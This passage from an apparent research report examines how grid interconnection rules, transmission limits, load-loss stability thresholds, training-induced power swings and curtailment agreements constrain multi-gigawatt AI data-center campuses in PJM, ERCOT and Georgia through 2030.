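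The proposal therefore does little for developers who could start a study now. A two-year study that began in December 2026 would finish in December 2028, within weeks of when the first 12-month study would finish. If a campus needs a four-year transmission project completed by the end of 2030, that two-year study would finish two years too late. The new process could significantly help campuses planned for the early 2030s, but PJM's largest grid-powered sites in 2030 will depend mostly on connections already in progress.

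### Texas

Texas makes its own rules for large loads. The procedure that its commission approved in May 2025 took effect on December 15, according to Compute Law Blog. It replaced a temporary procedure, in use since March 2022, that ERCOT had designed for about 40 to 50 large loads. The developer notifies ERCOT and the utility that would connect the site. Under Senate Bill 6, a state law passed in 2025, the developer pays at least $100,000 for the initial transmission study. The next step is an intermediate agreement with the utility.

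Studying each request separately became difficult as applications multiplied. If ten campuses want to use the same lines, the result for each depends on how many of the others go ahead. ERCOT therefore plans to study many requests together, starting with a group it calls Batch Zero. It also proposed that applicants disclose similar requests made elsewhere, so that its engineers don't plan for the same campus twice. AEPSC, which provides services to AEP's utilities, supported the plan in March in its *PGRR Comments* (2026), calling it "a reasonable framework for moving forward".

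Studying connection requests in batches gives ERCOT a more realistic view of total demand, but it makes each campus partly dependent on the timing of the others. If a large project withdraws, ERCOT may have to reconsider which upgrades the rest need. A developer who misses one batch may have to wait for another.

In August 2026, the governor paused approvals for large loads. A pause does the most harm to a project that has finished its studies and is ready to connect. A developer at an earlier stage can use the time to order equipment or put up buildings, although lenders may hesitate to fund construction without an approved supply. The effect on 2030 is hard to judge because it depends on how long the pause lasts. A few months would matter little to a campus whose buildings take two years, but a longer delay could use up the time needed for transmission upgrades.

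ERCOT, in Texas, relies mainly on electricity prices to attract new power plants and, unlike PJM, does not hold a capacity auction several years ahead. Texas therefore has no equivalent of PJM's 6,831 MW figure, but a shortage of plants could still limit how much power a campus gets during a heat wave or winter storm.

### Starting before the grid connection is ready

Generating power on site lets a developer start using computers while the utility studies or builds the connection, as SpaceXAI did at Colossus 2. The developer still needs turbines, a fuel supply, air permits and its own backup.

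On-site generation can also reduce the size of the connection a campus needs. In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to create a service that would let loads connected alongside power plants pay for grid service covering only part of their demand. Perkins Coie's *FERC Orders PJM To Revise Tariff To Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* (2026) gives FERC's example of a 1,000 MW campus with 900 MW of on-site generation. The campus could buy 100 MW of firm service, and PJM would plan transmission and capacity for only that amount. The developer would have to install equipment that keeps the campus from drawing more than that from the grid, so if the power plant failed, the computers would have to shut down or switch to another on-site supply.

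A campus that kept ordinary grid service would gain less from generating its own power. PJM has proposed that, with some exemptions, a customer can subtract no more than 50 MW of on-site generation when calculating its grid use. Under that rule, a 1,000 MW campus running entirely on its own turbines would still count as a 950 MW load.

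## How much load transmission lines and grid stability allow at one point

The capacity of the lines into a site and the grid's ability to survive a sudden loss of demand physically limit how much grid power a campus can draw. Line capacity is the easier limit to meet, because two lines can usually supply a 1 GW campus and a few of the largest could supply 5 GW. In Texas, if a campus drawing more than 3.2 GW disconnected all at once, the lost demand would exceed what the grid operator, ERCOT, considers safe.

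### What one line can carry

A transmission line heats up as it carries current, and its metal conductors expand and sag toward the ground. Its thermal limit is the highest current it can carry without sagging too low or damaging the metal. The limit is lower on hot, still days, when demand is often high. Nearly all transmission lines carry alternating current on three sets of conductors, and the power at the thermal limit is roughly:

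power = √3 × voltage × current

Utilities use high voltages for large flows because a given current delivers more power at a higher voltage. A 345-kilovolt (kV) line that can carry 3,000 amperes delivers up to 1.8 GW, and a 500 kV line with the same current delivers 2.6 GW. The largest American lines operate at 765 kV, and one carrying 4,000 amperes delivers 5.3 GW.

Long lines reach a voltage limit before their thermal limit. Heavy current makes the voltage fall along the line, and if it falls too far, equipment at the receiving end malfunctions and the voltage of a whole area can collapse. Engineers compare lines by their surge impedance loading, the power at which voltage stays nearly level along the line. Typical values are 0.4 GW at 345 kV, 1 GW at 500 kV and 2.3 GW at 765 kV. By a common rule of thumb, a 300-mile line can carry about its surge impedance loading, while a line of a few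 miles can run close to its thermal limit. Capacitors and similar equipment can raise the voltage limit somewhat.

### Planning for the loss of a line

Lightning, storms and broken equipment regularly put transmission lines out of service. American planners therefore have to show that the grid would stay within its limits after losing any one line, transformer or generator. They may let a customer go dark if its only line fails, but a developer with billions of dollars in chips is unlikely to accept that, and the sudden loss of the campus would itself disturb the grid. The campus needs enough lines to carry its full load with one of them missing:

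lines needed = (campus load ÷ capacity per line, rounded up) + 1

In the table, the low end of each range is for lines a few miles long, and the high end is for 300-mile lines. Campus sizes are given as facility power.

| Line voltage | Typical capacity per line | Lines for 1 GW | Lines for 5 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 345 kV | 0.4–1.8 GW | 2–4 | 4–14 |
| 500 kV | 1.0–2.6 GW | 2 | 3–6 |
| 765 kV | 2.3–5.3 GW | 2 | 2–4 |

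Building only the minimum number of lines leaves very little margin. If two short 765 kV lines served a 5 GW campus and one failed, the other would run at 94% of its thermal limit. The campus would also have no backup whenever one line was down for maintenance. A cautious utility would probably build three lines and put them on separate routes, since a single accident can disable two lines that share towers. The site also needs a spare transformer to cover failures and maintenance.

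These capacities make Elon Musk's claim about Colossus 2 physically plausible, because even one 500 kV line could carry "almost a gigawatt". But lines into a site are only useful if the wider network can supply them with enough power. PJM was serving about 100 GW on the morning of July 22, 2026, so a 5 GW campus would have added about 5% to the region's load at one location. Line capacity doesn't rule out a 5 GW site by 2030, but regional lines are slow to build, so such a site is unlikely unless the lines it needs already exist or are under construction.

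### Why losing load is dangerous

The output of power plants has to match consumption from moment to moment. When a large load disappears, the plants at first keep producing the same amount. The surplus energy speeds up their turbines and generators, so the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second). If it rises far enough, generators disconnect to protect themselves, which can turn the surplus into a shortage. Voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines.

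Engineers have traditionally planned for losing a big power plant, not a big customer, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the reliability standards for the American grid.

The same loss of load raises the frequency much more on a small grid than on a large one. ERCOT (2025) describes an event in far west Texas in which a circuit breaker failed and a short circuit lasted about a third of a second, several times longer than normal. Hundreds of customers reduced their demand by about 1,560 MW. Oil and gas sites accounted for the largest share, and ten large electronic loads accounted for only 162 MW. The frequency rose to 60.235 Hz and took more than 12 minutes to recover. When data centers on the much larger eastern grid dropped about 1,500 MW in 2024, the frequency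 rose to only 60.047 Hz. The effect per megawatt lost was about five times as large in Texas.

Voltage is a more local problem than frequency, so the size of the eastern grid protects a campus in Virginia less than the frequency figures suggest.

### The Virginia events of 2024 and 2026

On July 10, 2024, a lightning arrestor, a device that protects a line from surges, failed on a 230 kV line. Automatic equipment tried several times to switch the line back on, and each attempt caused another short circuit. The area had six voltage dips in 82 seconds. The grid's protection worked correctly and ended each short circuit within 66 milliseconds, but the voltage fell to 25–40% of normal during the short circuits.

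Data centers have uninterruptible power supplies that take over instantly during a voltage dip. Most use batteries and return the load to the grid moments after the voltage recovers. Others use a flywheel and a diesel engine, and staff usually have to reconnect them by hand. NERC found that the controls at many of the data centers also counted the dips. After three within a minute, they switched the site to backup power until someone switched it back. About 1,260 MW dropped off the grid at the third dip and stayed off for hours.

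The event of July 22, 2026, was about two and a half times as large. PJM reports that a mechanical failure took out another 230 kV line in northern Virginia at 7:56 a.m. Data centers with 2,970 MW of demand switched to backup power. This drop in demand on the grid raised the voltage, and a further 1,099 MW disconnected in response.

| | July 10, 2024 | July 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial failure | Lightning arrestor on a 230 kV line | Mechanical failure on a 230 kV line |
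| Load lost | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Main trigger | Third voltage dip within a minute | Voltage disturbance, then high voltage |
| Recovery | Frequency normal in about 4 minutes | Supply and demand back within limits in 9 minutes |

Published totals for the 2026 event differ. McLaughlin (2026), in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*, reported that day that PJM had lost more than 3 GW, and PJM later put the loss at nearly 3.9 GW. The two waves add up to 4,069 MW, but PJM's total load fell by 3,779 MW, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, possibly because some demand returned or grew between the waves.

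The grid survived both events without serious damage. Sensors as far away as Chicago registered the 2026 disturbance, which PJM called the largest such event in its history. Customers in northern Virginia reported flickering lights, and PJM's operators had to reduce generation quickly and lower the voltage. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centers "should not disconnect from the grid."

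In both events, many separate buildings reacted to the same disturbance. A single multi-gigawatt campus could react the same way if every building had the same power supplies and settings. The second wave in 2026 is more worrying because it shows that one group of data centers can cause another to disconnect from the grid.

### ERCOT's 3,200 MW threshold

ERCOT has calculated that Texas can lose up to 3,200 MW of load at once and still keep its grid frequency stable (*Results of Final Ad Hoc Interim VRT Assessment for Large Loads*, 2026). In June 2026, it identified four groups of large loads that could exceed this limit if each load used its full approved power and a single disturbance disconnected the whole group. *Final Ad Hoc Interim Voltage Ride-Through Assessment for Large Loads* (Cheng, 2026) places two of the groups in north and north-central Texas. Each group was still using less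 than 3,200 MW, but ERCOT warned that it might have to restrict them if they grew.

A campus drawing 1.3 GW would take up about 40% of the threshold. A 5 GW campus would exceed it by 1.8 GW, so at least 36% of its load would have to stay connected through any disturbance, even if no other customer disconnected. In practice, a voltage dip that affected the campus would probably affect neighboring customers too. ERCOT's *FAQ* (2025) gives 3,055 MW as the approved capacity of all the large electronic loads then operating in its West zone, a total that one very large campus could match in 2030.

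On-site generation reduces the sudden loss of demand on the grid only if the generators stop when the computers do. A 5 GW campus that generates 3 GW of its own normally draws 2 GW from the grid. If the computers and generators go offline together, the grid loses 2 GW of demand. If the computers go offline but the generators keep feeding 3 GW into the grid, the effect is the same as losing 5 GW of demand.

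Since February 2026, every new large load in Texas has had to go through a quarterly stability assessment before it first draws power. If the assessment finds that a disturbance could disconnect more than 3,200 MW of load, ERCOT lets the new load connect only under an operating limit. This threshold is not a legal maximum for one site, so a developer could finish a 5 GW campus but be unable to use all of it at certain times.

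### Separate connections and ride-through

One way to limit how much load a single equipment failure can disconnect, such as a broken transformer or a lost line, is to divide a campus into blocks with their own lines and substations. If a utility set that limit at 1 GW, a 5 GW campus would need at least five blocks. This division protects much less against a voltage dip, which reaches every block at nearly the same moment.

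The remedy for dips is ride-through, a load's ability to stay connected during a brief disturbance. A data center with batteries can often do this already, by using them to power the computers for a fraction of a second and then returning to the grid without starting its generators. Where a setting causes the disconnection, such as the rule triggered by three dips, the owner may only need to change that setting. Sites with flywheels and diesel engines may need new equipment, or at least new controls.

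Cooling is harder to protect because large motors and their electronic drives can stop during a deep voltage dip. ERCOT proposed a ride-through rule for Texas after many events in three years, described by Gravois (2026) in *NOGRR 282 and NPRR 1308*, in which large electronic loads disconnected or cut their demand even though the grid's protection worked as designed. Developers objected that their cooling equipment could not ride through very deep dips. In its *NOGRR Comments* (2026), ERCOT offered to exempt cooling when the voltage falls below 35% of normal.

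Voltage fell below that level in parts of Virginia in 2024, so the exemption could apply in a real event. At a peak PUE of 1.3, cooling and other building loads make up 23% of facility power. If the computers stayed on the grid, a 5 GW campus could lose up to about 1.2 GW of demand, well under ERCOT's threshold.

### PJM's proposals and the NERC standards

On September 8, 2026, seven weeks after the Virginia event, PJM presented its own ride-through requirements. Large computational loads, including data centers and cryptocurrency mines, would have to stay connected through any fault that the grid's protection clears normally (PJM, 2026). FERC had criticized PJM in June for having no such rule and no limit on how quickly a large load may change its demand.

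PJM filed the proposal with FERC on November 16. It covers computational loads of 50 MW or more and would take effect on January 16, 2027. A new campus would have to show that it complies before connecting. An existing one would have a year from the effective date or from the start of its commercial operation, whichever is later. PJM (2026) says the rules would have reduced the effect of the July event if data centers had followed them. That is probably right, since the data centers' own controls caused the loss. PJM already serves about 10 GW of these loads but expects to add far more by 2030, so most of the demand under the rules would be new.

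NERC's national standards will take longer. On July 16, six days before the Virginia event, FERC ordered NERC to file its first standards for computational loads by December 31, 2026. *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reported in October that the draft standards would apply to loads of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kV or higher. NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

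NERC's first standards do not set minimum ride-through requirements. PJM expects NERC to add those in 2027. Texas RE, NERC's regional body for Texas, estimated that FERC would approve the first set in the first quarter of 2027 and that drafting of the technical standards would follow. If FERC accepts PJM's filing, developers in PJM will face a binding ride-through rule well before a national one takes effect.

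The electronics in wind and solar farms also used to disconnect from the grid too readily. ESIG warns that adding requirements after equipment is installed is expensive and technically difficult, as the industry learned from those farms. There is still time to set requirements for a 2030 campus, because most of its power equipment has not been ordered yet.

### How training makes demand swing

A campus that stays connected can still disturb the grid, because training makes its demand rise and fall in a regular rhythm. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by staff at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, describes how all the chips compute at close to full power in each training step, then drop to near idle while they exchange results. Because the chips pause together, their power swings add up instead of averaging out.

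An H100's power falls by about 80% almost instantly, according to *EasyRider* (2026). For 50,000 H100s at 700 W each, that is a 28 MW swing from the chips alone. Choukse and colleagues report that demand can swing by tens of megawatts within a single data center. In their power readings from a large H100 training job, most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or cycles of a third of a second to five seconds.

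The rhythm matters because parts of the grid have natural frequencies, like a child's swing, and small pushes at the right moments can build up into large oscillations. Choukse and colleagues list three ranges:

| Frequency | What can oscillate |
|---|---|
| Below 1 Hz | Distant regions of the grid, against one another |
| About 1–2.5 Hz | Generators in the same plant or in nearby plants |
| 7 to over 100 Hz | The shafts of large turbine generators |

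Power fluctuations from training overlap most clearly with the regional range. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts a training step at one to ten seconds, or 0.1–1 Hz. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes faster fluctuations of 5–30 Hz on top of this slow cycle, and these could affect turbine shafts. The servers' power supplies should weaken the fastest changes, since they spread even an abrupt change over roughly 50 milliseconds, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026).

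In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida set off oscillations across the eastern grid when its output swung by about 200 MW. The oscillations stopped only when operators took the unit out of service, but they caused no serious disruption. The AI chips on a 1 GW campus use roughly 400 MW, so if they all worked on one job and their power use dropped by 80% at once, demand would swing by about 320 MW. On a 5 GW campus, it would swing by 1.6 GW.

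Those are worst cases, because developers overlap some computing with communication and a campus rarely gives every chip to one run. There is also little evidence of harm to the grid. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites monitoring reports that link AI data centers to oscillations near 1 Hz, but its own analysis uses modeled demand because no measurements from next-generation sites were public.

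Some utilities limit rapid swings in a site's demand. Southern Company, which owns utilities in Georgia and other southeastern states, allows swings of no more than 10 MW at any frequency between 0.1 and 5 Hz, and no more than 2.5 MW between 5 and 55 Hz. A 1 GW campus with the worst-case swing would have to cut that swing by more than 90% to comply.

### Smoothing the swings

The simplest method is to keep the chips busy while they wait. Choukse and colleagues built a program called Firefly that detects drops in activity and runs useless matrix multiplications to fill them. It could keep power at the chips' full rating and slowed training by less than 5%, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in a 2030 training run. But it wastes electricity, and its monitoring takes up many CPU cores.

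Newer chips can do part of this smoothing in hardware. Nvidia's GB200 systems have controls that limit how fast a chip's power can rise or fall and set a minimum power level. A high minimum wastes energy, so operators have to weigh smoother demand against a larger electricity bill.

Energy storage avoids most of that waste. In the *EasyRider* design, capacitors and inductors in each rack absorb the fastest changes and batteries handle the slower ones. The batteries must deliver a lot of power but store very little energy. For a 320 MW swing that repeats every ten seconds, they would supply 160 MW for five seconds and then recharge for five, which takes about 0.2 MWh of usable storage.

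The drop in power when a job stops completely is much harder to smooth. Suppose a training run crashed and demand fell by the same 320 MW, and the grid operator limited changes to 20 MW a minute, as SPP does. The campus would have to reduce its draw from the grid over 16 minutes and store or waste about 43 MWh, some 200 times as much. PJM has not yet proposed a ramp limit, so developers there can't yet tell how much storage they will need to meet one.

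## Connecting sooner by agreeing to cut demand

A campus can sometimes get grid power earlier by accepting non-firm service, which lets the utility or grid operator reduce its supply under agreed conditions. With firm service, the usual kind, the campus has to wait until the grid could supply it in full even on the hottest afternoon of the year. If the cuts, called curtailment, total 1% of the energy a campus could use, a training run typically loses 1–5% of its computation, far less than a developer would lose by waiting a year for firm service.

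### Why a busy grid has spare capacity

Utilities build enough power plants and lines for the highest demand they expect, which may last only a few hours a year. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), found that average demand was only 53% of peak demand across 22 of the largest American balancing authorities.

Suppose a region can serve a peak of 100 GW and a developer adds a 5 GW campus. The campus can run at full power whenever other customers use 95 GW or less, but it has to cut its use by 3 GW when they use 98 GW. The region needs more power plants only if the campus has to run at full power during the few hours when other customers use more than 95 GW.

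The same is true of transmission. Planners normally assume that a new load will draw its maximum power when the grid is most strained, and Norris and colleagues note that the slowest and most expensive upgrades are often for those conditions. In some cases the campus would have to cut its demand only after a line or generator failed. Two short 500 kV lines that can each carry 2.6 GW provide 2.6 GW of firm supply, because either one might fail. If the campus could halve its demand as soon as one failed, the same lines could supply up to 5.2 GW the rest of the time. The campus would also have to run at half power during maintenance on either line, and a sudden 2.6 GW cut could disturb the grid.

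Avoiding a grid upgrade can save years. In 2024, transformers took 2 to 5 years to arrive, and some utilities reported connection delays of up to 7 to 10 years. A campus with non-firm service still needs its own substation, so it still has to wait for equipment.

### The Duke University estimate

Norris and colleagues used hourly demand data from 2016 to 2024 for balancing authorities that serve 95% of the country's peak load. For each one, they took the highest summer and winter peaks in those nine years as the most the system could serve. They then added a constant new load to every hour and counted whatever exceeded the seasonal peak as curtailment:

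curtailment rate = energy above the seasonal peak ÷ energy the new load would use at full power all year

They increased the new load until the average rate over the nine years reached a chosen limit. The table gives the national totals.

| Curtailment rate | New load the grid could serve | Hours a year with any cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
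| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

The rates are shares of energy, not of time. A 0.25% rate corresponds to cuts in about 1% of the year's hours, because most cuts are partial. In 88% of the hours with a cut, the new load could keep at least half its power.

At a 0.25% curtailment rate, PJM had room for 13.3 GW of new load, ERCOT for 6.5 GW and Southern Company for 6.4 GW. A 5 GW campus would use more than a third of PJM's room and over three quarters of Southern Company's. If the campus were the only new load in its region, its curtailment rate would be below 0.25%, because the estimate assumes that new loads use all the available room.

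### What the estimate leaves out

The Duke method's most important omission is the transmission network: it treats each region as if power could flow freely from any plant to any customer. A campus could stay within the regional limit and still overload the lines around it, so the study can't show whether any particular site could connect. Norris and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn against concluding that the country can do without new lines or power plants. The omission matters more for one very large campus than for the national total, because all of the campus's demand is in one place.

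The historical peaks may also be a poor guide to what the grid can serve now. About 15 GW of generation in PJM has retired since 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first*. New plants have replaced some of it, but PJM's latest capacity auction still fell 6.8 GW short of its reliability requirement. Data centers connected since 2024 have also used some of the spare capacity.

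A nine-year average understates curtailment in the worst years. A campus with an average rate of 0.25% would have to cut more than that in a year with a severe heat wave or winter storm, and that might be the year of its largest training run.

Other assumptions make the estimate too low. The study did not count the reserves that power systems have above their highest past peak. It also assumed that new loads would draw full power all the time, while an AI campus probably averages 60–80% of its capacity. These errors partly offset the ones that make the estimate too high, but they don't make up for leaving out transmission limits.

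The Nicholas Institute (2026), the Duke center that published the study, has since examined how utilities could make flexibility dependable. It describes load flexibility as a "binding, enforceable commitment" to reduce demand when a utility or grid operator instructs. The commitment has to be binding because a planner cannot plan for one less power plant if the campus is free to ignore the instruction.

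### Three ways to comply

The first option is to do less computing. An operator can lower the chips' voltage and frequency, which saves power but slows them down. It can also pause less urgent work, move some of it to another campus, or stop a training run. Within one run, the chips have to keep pace with each other, so it is simpler to slow them all by the same amount than to switch some off.

Customers' requests can't be delayed the way a training run can, so a campus that mostly serves customers could cut less of its demand, unless other sites could take over the work. Norris and colleagues cite an EPRI estimate that serving customers accounts for about 60% of an AI model's annual energy use.

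Batteries let the computers keep running during a cut. Replacing 1 GW for 2.5 hours, the average length of a cut at the 1% rate, takes 2.5 GWh of storage. That is more than 10,000 times what a 1 GW campus needs to smooth the swings of a training run. A battery of that size would run out in any cut longer than average. OpenAI's partners are financing battery storage in Michigan alongside power from the local utility, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs* (2026).

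On-site generators can cover longer cuts. Gas turbines suit this best, because gigawatt-scale diesel generators could trigger stricter federal permitting long before they reached the 85 hours a year in the lowest Duke scenario. Regulators can make exceptions in an emergency, as in May 2026, when a Department of Energy order let PJM call on large loads with backup generation as a last resort before rolling blackouts.

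### What trials have shown

Engineers have tested flexible data centers for more than a decade. In field studies published in 2012, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that data centers could typically cut their load by 10% within 6 to 15 minutes. Google has since postponed non-urgent computing during grid emergencies in Oregon, Nebraska, the Southeast, Europe and Taiwan.

In a closer test of AI work in Phoenix in 2025, the startup Emerald AI cut the power of a 256-chip cluster by 25% for three hours by slowing or pausing jobs tagged as able to wait. The reduction was at most about 0.1 MW, so a 1 GW cut would be roughly 10,000 times as large. Nvidia has tried a similar system in the United Kingdom, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI introduces program to reduce AI data center energy demand*.

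Bitcoin mines provide evidence at a larger scale. By 2023, more than 750 MW of mining load had registered with ERCOT as "controllable load resources", which ERCOT can turn down within preset limits. One mining company cut its demand by up to 95% at peak times, and in one month it earned more from doing so than from mining. This suggests that a site can drop its load quickly, but it is weaker evidence that an AI company would want to, because mining computers work independently of one another and are cheap compared with AI chips.

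These trials make the technical case for flexibility fairly convincing, but they don't show how dozens of interruptions would affect a frontier training run on hundreds of thousands of chips.

### What curtailment costs a training run

A 1 GW campus with Nvidia's Rubin chips could perform about 1.8e28 FLOP in 100 days of 8-bit training. Stopping completely for 0.25% of that time (6 hours) would lose 4.5e25 FLOP, 1% (24 hours) would lose 1.8e26, and 5% (120 hours) would lose 9.0e26. Even the smallest loss is about twice the computation that trained GPT-4, but it would make little difference to a run of this size.

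The loss would be about the same under the Duke rates if computing fell in proportion to power. It might be slightly lower, because slowing a chip usually reduces its power use by a larger percentage than its speed. The loss would be largest if the developer stopped the whole run whenever the grid operator asked for even a small reduction.

Restarts add to that. The table assumes that each stop adds 30 minutes for saving a copy of the model (a checkpoint), reloading it and getting all the chips working again. Dividing the Duke study's hours by the average length of a cut gives about 50, 150 and 410 stops a year.

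| Curtailment rate | Loss if computing falls with power | Loss if the run stops for every cut | Extra loss from restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 4.5e25 FLOP (0.25%) | 1.7e26 FLOP (1.0%) | 0.3% |
| 1% | 1.8e26 FLOP (1%) | 7.5e26 FLOP (4.2%) | 0.8% |
| 5% | 9.0e26 FLOP (5%) | 3.8e27 FLOP (21%) | 2.3% |

At the 5% rate, the developer's response affects the training run more than the amount of energy lost does. Slowing the run during cuts reduces its computation by 5%, while stopping it for every cut reduces it by over 23%.

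The 30-minute figure depends on having time to save a checkpoint. For a ten-trillion-parameter model, a full checkpoint might take 14 bytes per parameter, or 140 terabytes. Saving it in five minutes would require writing about half a terabyte per second, which is demanding but realistic for a cluster of this size. If the operator couldn't finish in time, it would lose all the work since the previous checkpoint. A ten-minute battery would mostly prevent this.

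The season also matters. In the Duke results, 92% of California's cuts came in winter, and 92% of those at Arizona Public Service came in summer. A 100-day run that covered the whole peak season could face nearly a full year's cuts, which would multiply the percentages for the lower two rates by up to 3.7. A developer who started the run just after the peak season would avoid most of the cuts.

### The value of an earlier start

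A 1 GW Rubin campus performs about 6.6e28 FLOP in a full year. If non-firm service lets it open a year early, it gains nearly all of that. If the cuts then continued indefinitely at the 1% rate, and the developer stopped the run for every one of them, they would take 20 years to cancel out a one-year head start and 40 years to cancel out a two-year head start. At the 5% rate, they would take a little over four years for a one-year head start and eight and a half years for a two-year head start.

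Many non-firm services are temporary, which makes them easier to accept. If the campus has to cut demand only until the grid upgrades are finished, it gets firm service on the same day it would otherwise have opened, and all the computing it does before then is extra.

An earlier connection could determine whether a campus can complete a training run by the end of 2030. Under PJM's proposed study process, a campus that needs two years of upgrades would connect in late November 2030 at the earliest, so a 100-day run would not finish until March 2031. If the campus got power a year earlier, it could finish a run of 300 days or more before the end of 2030.

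Connecting sooner also means buying older chips, which reduces this advantage. If efficiency improves by 33% a year, a campus that buys its chips a year earlier gets about 25% less computation from each watt. A long training run loses more computation this way than from the cuts at the 1% rate, but a developer who waits for better chips has no campus running in the meantime.

### The services on offer

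SPP and PJM have the most detailed arrangements. SPP already offers conditional service, and the other four in the table are proposals from November 2026.

| Service | How long it lasts | When the campus has to cut |
|---|---|---|
| SPP conditional service | Up to 7 years | When the unfinished grid can't supply it |
| SPP price-triggered service | 1–10 years | When the local price exceeds $25 per MWh |
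| PJM interim service | Until upgrades are complete | When PJM directs it |
| PJM firm contract demand | Ongoing | Whenever it would exceed the amount of firm power it bought |
| PJM non-firm contract demand | Ongoing | When PJM directs it |

SPP's price-triggered service is available only where the grid needs no new upgrades. SPP would cut off the campus's supply whenever the local price exceeds $25. Holland & Knight notes that other grid operators have proposed much higher triggers. Since $25 isn't an unusual wholesale price, the cuts could total far more than 5% of the year. The service makes sense for a campus that has its own generators and buys grid power when it is cheap, but not for one that depends on the grid.

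PJM's three services began with a December 2025 FERC order about campuses built beside power plants. In June 2026, FERC clarified that customers with other on-site generation could use them too, according to National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation* (2026). A campus can combine the two contract-demand services, for example by buying a little firm power for its most important work and using non-firm power for the rest.

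Customers of all three PJM services would have to show they can reduce their demand within five minutes. To cut 1 GW in that time, a campus would have to reduce its demand by 200 MW a minute, ten times the rate SPP normally allows. The first time a campus failed to obey an instruction, PJM would suspend its service for 120 days, longer than many training runs. After a second failure, PJM would end the campus's service.

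Texas makes some cuts compulsory. Under Senate Bill 6, loads of 75 MW or more that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility disconnect them when ERCOT orders rolling blackouts. Even a campus with firm service may therefore lose power in the worst emergencies. Such blackouts are rare, so this should have little effect on a training run's total FLOP.

### Why FERC rejected PJM's compulsory plan

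PJM had first tried to make curtailment a condition of connecting. Its board approved the plan on July 27, 2026, according to Mondaq's *PJM Board Directs FERC Filing On Reliability Backstop Procurement*. New loads of 50 MW or more would have had to secure enough generating capacity of their own by June 1, 2027. PJM would have curtailed those that didn't before calling on customers it already pays to reduce demand. It would have compensated the curtailed loads at half the penalty rate in its existing programs.

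FERC rejected most of this plan on October 9. One reason was jurisdiction, since the plan would have told states and utilities which customers to cut off and how to set rates, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers*. PJM has no authority to curtail individual sites, so it would have relied on utilities and state governments to make the cuts.

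The other reason, Howland reported, was that the plan might be discriminatory, because a new campus could have lost power while an existing one with the same demand stayed on. FERC kept only the plan's registry of large loads.

The decision did not establish that data centers should keep their power while homes lose theirs. FERC commissioner David Rosner said data centers without critical functions should lose power first in an emergency, but that states have to write the rules. Texas could impose its requirement because its legislature passed it. Rosner also wanted grid operators to use voluntary demand reductions before any forced ones, the opposite of PJM's proposed order.

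PJM's November proposals have a better chance because FERC ordered the new services and customers choose whether to take them. But a campus that prefers firm service doesn't have to offer any flexibility, so PJM can't use these services to manage all its new demand.

### OpenAI's planned campus in Georgia

OpenAI has agreed to make its power demand flexible at Project Camellia, its planned campus in Effingham County, near Savannah. In *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026), the company says it is contracting with Georgia Power for 3.2 GW, which the utility will deliver in phases between 2028 and 2032. OpenAI says the campus will reduce its consumption when demand is high, before residential customers are affected.

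Under a 25-year agreement, Georgia Power can cut the campus's supply by up to 1,000 MW, which the utility calls one of the country's largest such commitments by a single facility (Georgia Power, 2026). It can do this at certain times to support the grid, and may not have to wait for an emergency. A full cut would leave the finished campus with 2.2 GW. The campus would lose about 0.3% of its annual computing capacity if the full cut lasted 85 hours a year, and 1.3% if it lasted 366 hours.

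How often the cuts will happen is not public. In NRDC's *Transparency, Accountability Needed in Open AI Contract with Georgia Power*, a Sierra Club organizer accused Georgia Power of redacting the contract. Bob Sherrier of the Southern Environmental Law Center said his reaction was "tempered right now because there are no details", according to The Georgia Sun's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI will build a huge data center near Savannah*. Company representatives told residents that diesel generators would back up only part of the campus. OpenAI would therefore have to meet a full cut mostly by reducing its computing, unless it adds batteries or other generators.

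Skibell (2026) reported in *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia* that Georgia Power delayed the start of the agreement in mid-August. The state commission's staff then cleared the agreement without a public vote by the commissioners, according to CBS News' *Georgia Power gets clearance to serve OpenAI's massive AI data center*.

The agreement is good evidence that a leading AI company will accept cuts of this size, but much weaker evidence that doing so speeds up a connection. Georgia Power says the flexibility will let it invest in less new generation over the long term, but it doesn't say that OpenAI will get power sooner, and the first phase is still due only in 2028.

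### Would owners idle expensive chips?

Data centers have rarely joined programs that pay electricity users to reduce demand. Norris and colleagues say this is because data centers' contracts with their customers penalize downtime, sites with many tenants are hard to coordinate, and the payments have usually been too small to cover the cost.

By a rough calculation, payments at PJM's auction price cap would cover the cost of idle hardware at a 1 GW campus that stopped completely for 85 hours a year, but not at one that stopped for 366 hours. If the campus's computing hardware costs $30 billion and lasts five years, each idle hour wastes about $685,000, so 85 hours would cost $58 million and 366 hours would cost $250 million. At the cap of $325 per megawatt-day, an owner who could offer 1 GW of demand reduction would earn about $119 million a year. The loss would be greater if the chips earned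 more than they cost, as they must for the campus to make a profit.

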